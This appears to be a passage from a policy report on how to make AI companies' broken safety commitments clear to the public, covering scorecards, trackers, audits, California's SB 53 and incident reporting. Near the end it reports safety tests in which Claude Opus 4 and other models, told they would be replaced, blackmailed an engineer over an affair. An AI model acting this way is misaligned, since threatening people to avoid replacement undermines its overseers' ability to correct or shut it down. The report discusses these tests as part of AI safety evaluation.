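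Users also need a reason to seek out information. In the same setting, a safe product adds 0.4 to a user's payoff, an unsafe one subtracts 0.8, and following good media subtracts 0.05. With 90% accuracy, following good media is the best choice only if between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better refusing every product below that range and trusting every developer above it. Doubling the 0.05 to 0.1 narrows the range to between 41% and 82%.

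Safety can therefore fail in two ways. If users give up on AI altogether, good media lose their audience and developers have no reason to pay for safety. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% ended this way. Nobody knows which mixes are realistic, so this figure is not the probability of failure in real life. In the other cases, safety rose and fell in cycles. Once most developers were safe, users stopped checking, and unsafe developers took advantage until checking became worthwhile again.

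Reporters have their own interests too, and Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add them as players. As long as users are listening, a commentator in their model gains by investigating a developer only if

chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + cost of being wrong) > cost of investigating

This may help explain why capability thresholds get so little coverage. They take a lot of work to investigate, and a reporter who wrongly calls a revision harmless will rarely suffer for it, because few readers could spot the mistake. If thresholds were easier to understand, they would take less work to investigate, and mistakes about them would be more embarrassing.

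But the model of developers and users covers only harm to the users themselves, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. If an unsafe product served its users as well as a safe one but endangered other people, users in the model would adopt every product and never pay for information. Clear information about a broken risk commitment may therefore have to reach people with other reasons to act, such as voters, regulators or the company's staff.

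### Grades and scorecards

A letter grade costs readers almost nothing to understand. The Future of Life Institute hopes its AI Safety Index will improve developers' conduct by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table compares the overall results with the institute's grades from a year earlier:

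| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The Index got broken promises into the news. Iowa Public Radio carried a national programme's story about it, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark is not a neutral source, and four of the nine companies did not return the survey.

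The grades themselves are a poor guide to broken promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause between these two editions, and one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its score went up slightly. Safety frameworks are only one of the six areas, and the institute averages all six, so a grade one full letter lower in that area would take only

1 / 6 ≈ 0.17

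off the overall score. Anthropic would still have had a C+. The panel also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause, and their scores rose too. The panel and the indicators changed during the year, so the comparison is rough, but someone who saw only the grades would never guess that four companies had retreated.

The scorecard by Wang and colleagues is a more direct test, because its 30 indicators come word for word from the White House commitments. It also shows how hard vague promises are to judge. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. If both had awarded points at random at the average rate of 53%, they would have agreed on about half:

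0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

Their agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfection. The whole team then discussed the disputed scores and settled them.

Some companies also got points for doing very little. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but many of them had no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

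Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older scorecard, Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology companies on how they treat users' rights. The study, based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, concluded that the scorecard had given social movements clear and newsworthy information. Scorecards may therefore help mostly by giving people who already care about an issue information they can use.

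#### Lessons from restaurant hygiene

The best-known evidence that simple grades work comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants display in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurants then did better in inspections, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

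The health result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Other Southern California counties had the same apparent improvement without changing how they graded restaurants.

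Inspection scores can therefore improve without clear evidence that anyone is healthier. This problem would be worse for AI, because there are no hospital records that could show whether better grades had made a catastrophe less likely. Diners also have more reason than chatbot users to use a grade, because they are the ones who might fall ill. They see the grade at the door, while chatbot users see no safety grade when they open the product.

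### Trackers and deadlines

A missing document is easier to report when it has a due date. Trackers list what each company promised and when. The Midas Project, a watchdog that follows the Seoul commitments, noticed that xAI had missed its deadline.

Trackers often depend on a few dedicated people. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a site that compares developers' safety practices. When the Index came out in July 2026, Stein-Perlman had not updated the site since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. By July, it was missing most of the events a reader would want to check.

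A tracker is also little use if promises have no deadlines. The White House Accord of September 2026 had none at first, although Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". In December the six companies agreed to the deadlines below, as reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The last column lists what outsiders would need to judge whether a company had done the job properly.

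| Deadline | Promise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards |
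| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check that the company is complying | The committee's findings |

The dates help, because if a company has no auditor on New Year's Day, any reporter can explain what it promised and failed to do. But companies have to announce only the roadmap, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise. Meeting a deadline also doesn't show that the work was done well, since a company could hire a weak auditor on time.

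### Independent audits

People don't need to understand a capability threshold if they trust the auditor who checked it. The Accord gives them limited grounds for trust so far because, as Stan notes, it sets no date for auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a fair question, although Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter rules.

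The Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors more honest. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories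 cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose the auditor. But dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure than emissions, so honest auditors could still be wrong.

Outsiders can sometimes audit a product without the company's help, as the researchers who exposed biased face analysis in 2018 did. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test months later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). When the software guessed the sex of darker-skinned women, its error rates were:

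| | Named in 2018? | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This is good evidence that naming companies works, but not proof. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2018, so they might have been improving too.

The audit was unusually easy to understand because it reduced the problem to one number and it was easy to see who the errors could harm. Anyone with access to the software could also repeat it. Outsiders have no similar way to check how a developer secures its model weights or what it does with an unreleased model.

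### Turning a breach into a violation

"The company broke the law" is easier to understand than "the company departed from its safety framework". Since January 2026, SB 53 has made breaking some safety commitments illegal in California. A company that develops the most powerful models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, and must not make false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework.

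Google's 22-day delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have violated this law. Because Google called the release experimental, it could have tried to use an exemption for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but it had let anyone use the model.

SB 53 has two large gaps. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of what Anthropic was worth in June 2026. Being found to have broken the law would probably hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

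Even when a company has a legal duty to follow its safety framework, a breach still may not be obvious if the wording is so vague that experts disagree about what it requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

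Federal law could go further. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which Congress had passed:

- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Releasing one without approval would be about as legible as a breach can be.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. The victims could then hurt the company financially even if they had never been its customers.
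- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies' own promises would still matter a great deal.

All three would also create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. With such a regulator, the public has less need to understand each breach, but people would still need to notice if the regulator stopped doing its job. For this reason, commentators can investigate regulators in Balabanova and colleagues' model.

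### Public incident reports

A broken commitment usually lacks an event for journalists to cover, and an incident report gives them one. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also removes the pressure of being named.

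In October 2026, the federal government's AI task force asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Securities filings are another possible route. American regulators already require listed companies to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A similar rule for AI incidents would apply to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. But if the rule covered only incidents that matter to investors, companies could leave out harms that fall entirely on other people. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies already leave nearly all AI incidents out of their filings.

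If Congress listed exactly what AI companies must report, a company could no longer keep quiet on the grounds that its investors would not care. Congress did this for mining companies when it made them disclose their safety violations. The list for AI might include a model that escaped its test environment, a promised safety test that the company skipped, or a threshold that a model crossed.

### Could clearer information make things worse?

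Companies may learn to improve their grades without improving safety. Ho found in an earlier study that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A for hygiene, which made the grades useless to diners. An AI developer could similarly write an impressive framework without changing its practices. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. Surprise checks and unpublished tests would make cheating harder, but developers don't have to grant the access that both require. Until they do, grades will partly depend on how good a company's paperwork is.

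Simple labels can also hide disagreement among experts. The institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Two Bs and an F average to a C, the same as three Cs, so readers can't tell from the C whether a reviewer failed the company. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report lists the company with a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

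The choice of experts also matters. Axios points out that several prominent members of the panel share serious concerns about advanced AI. The panel strongly criticised Anthropic's new policy, while Williams and Freund came to like much of it. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add their own safeguards. Publishing the range of grades next to the average would show readers how much the panel disagreed, but it wouldn't help if all the members started from similar views.

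A more worrying objection is that audiences can punish openness. In May 2025 Anthropic published a long system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, set in a fictional company, the model worked as an assistant and learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. The blackmail made headlines, and people attacked Anthropic on social media for a danger the company had found and reported itself.

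A month later Anthropic ran a similar test that included other developers' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, so the model had not drawn similar headlines. Anyone who judged the companies by their press coverage that May would have thought Anthropic had an unusual problem.

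The attacks did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. Its valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, and it kept publishing awkward findings. A company that cared less about safety research might still have looked less closely for problems or published less.

If every developer has to run the same tests and publish the results, an honest one no longer stands out. SB 53 partly does this by making all large developers publish reports, but it lets them choose most of the tests. Scorecards can help by counting nondisclosure as a failure. Wang and colleagues gave a company no point when they could find no evidence, and the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first partly because of its "relatively strong transparency". Specialists therefore already reward openness to some extent, but a headline about blackmail reaches far more people than a C+ on a scorecard.

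### One breach in plain words

A specialist might describe xAI's missed deadline by writing that "xAI did not finalise its draft Risk Management Framework within the period specified in the draft, contrary to its undertakings under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments." This is accurate, but most readers would not know whether it mattered.

A plain version needs the promise, the date, the departure from the promise and the consequence:

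- **Promise:** xAI would publish a final version of its rules for preventing AI disasters.
- **Date:** 10 May 2025.
- **Departure:** It published them on 20 August, 102 days late.
- **Consequence:** It released Grok 4 on 9 July, and for six weeks there was no public report on the model's dangers.

In one sentence:

> xAI promised to publish its final rules for preventing AI disasters by 10 May 2025. It published them 102 days late, and for six weeks of that delay people were using its new model, Grok 4, with no public report on its dangers.

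The consequence of a broken commitment is the easiest part to get wrong. Nobody has shown that xAI put millions of people in danger, though that would make a better headline. People lost the chance to check, which is less exciting. Plain wording also doesn't guarantee a penalty. "Anthropic dropped its promise to pause" is shorter and clearer than any statement about xAI's framework, but dropping the promise did Anthropic very little harm.

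Some promises are too vague for a critic to explain a breach simply to non-experts. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) have a loose scope and no deadlines, so a critic would first have to prove that a model was covered and then explain how late is too late. Officials could catch this problem before anyone signs by trying to write a sentence describing a breach. If they can't, the promise needs a date or a clearer test.
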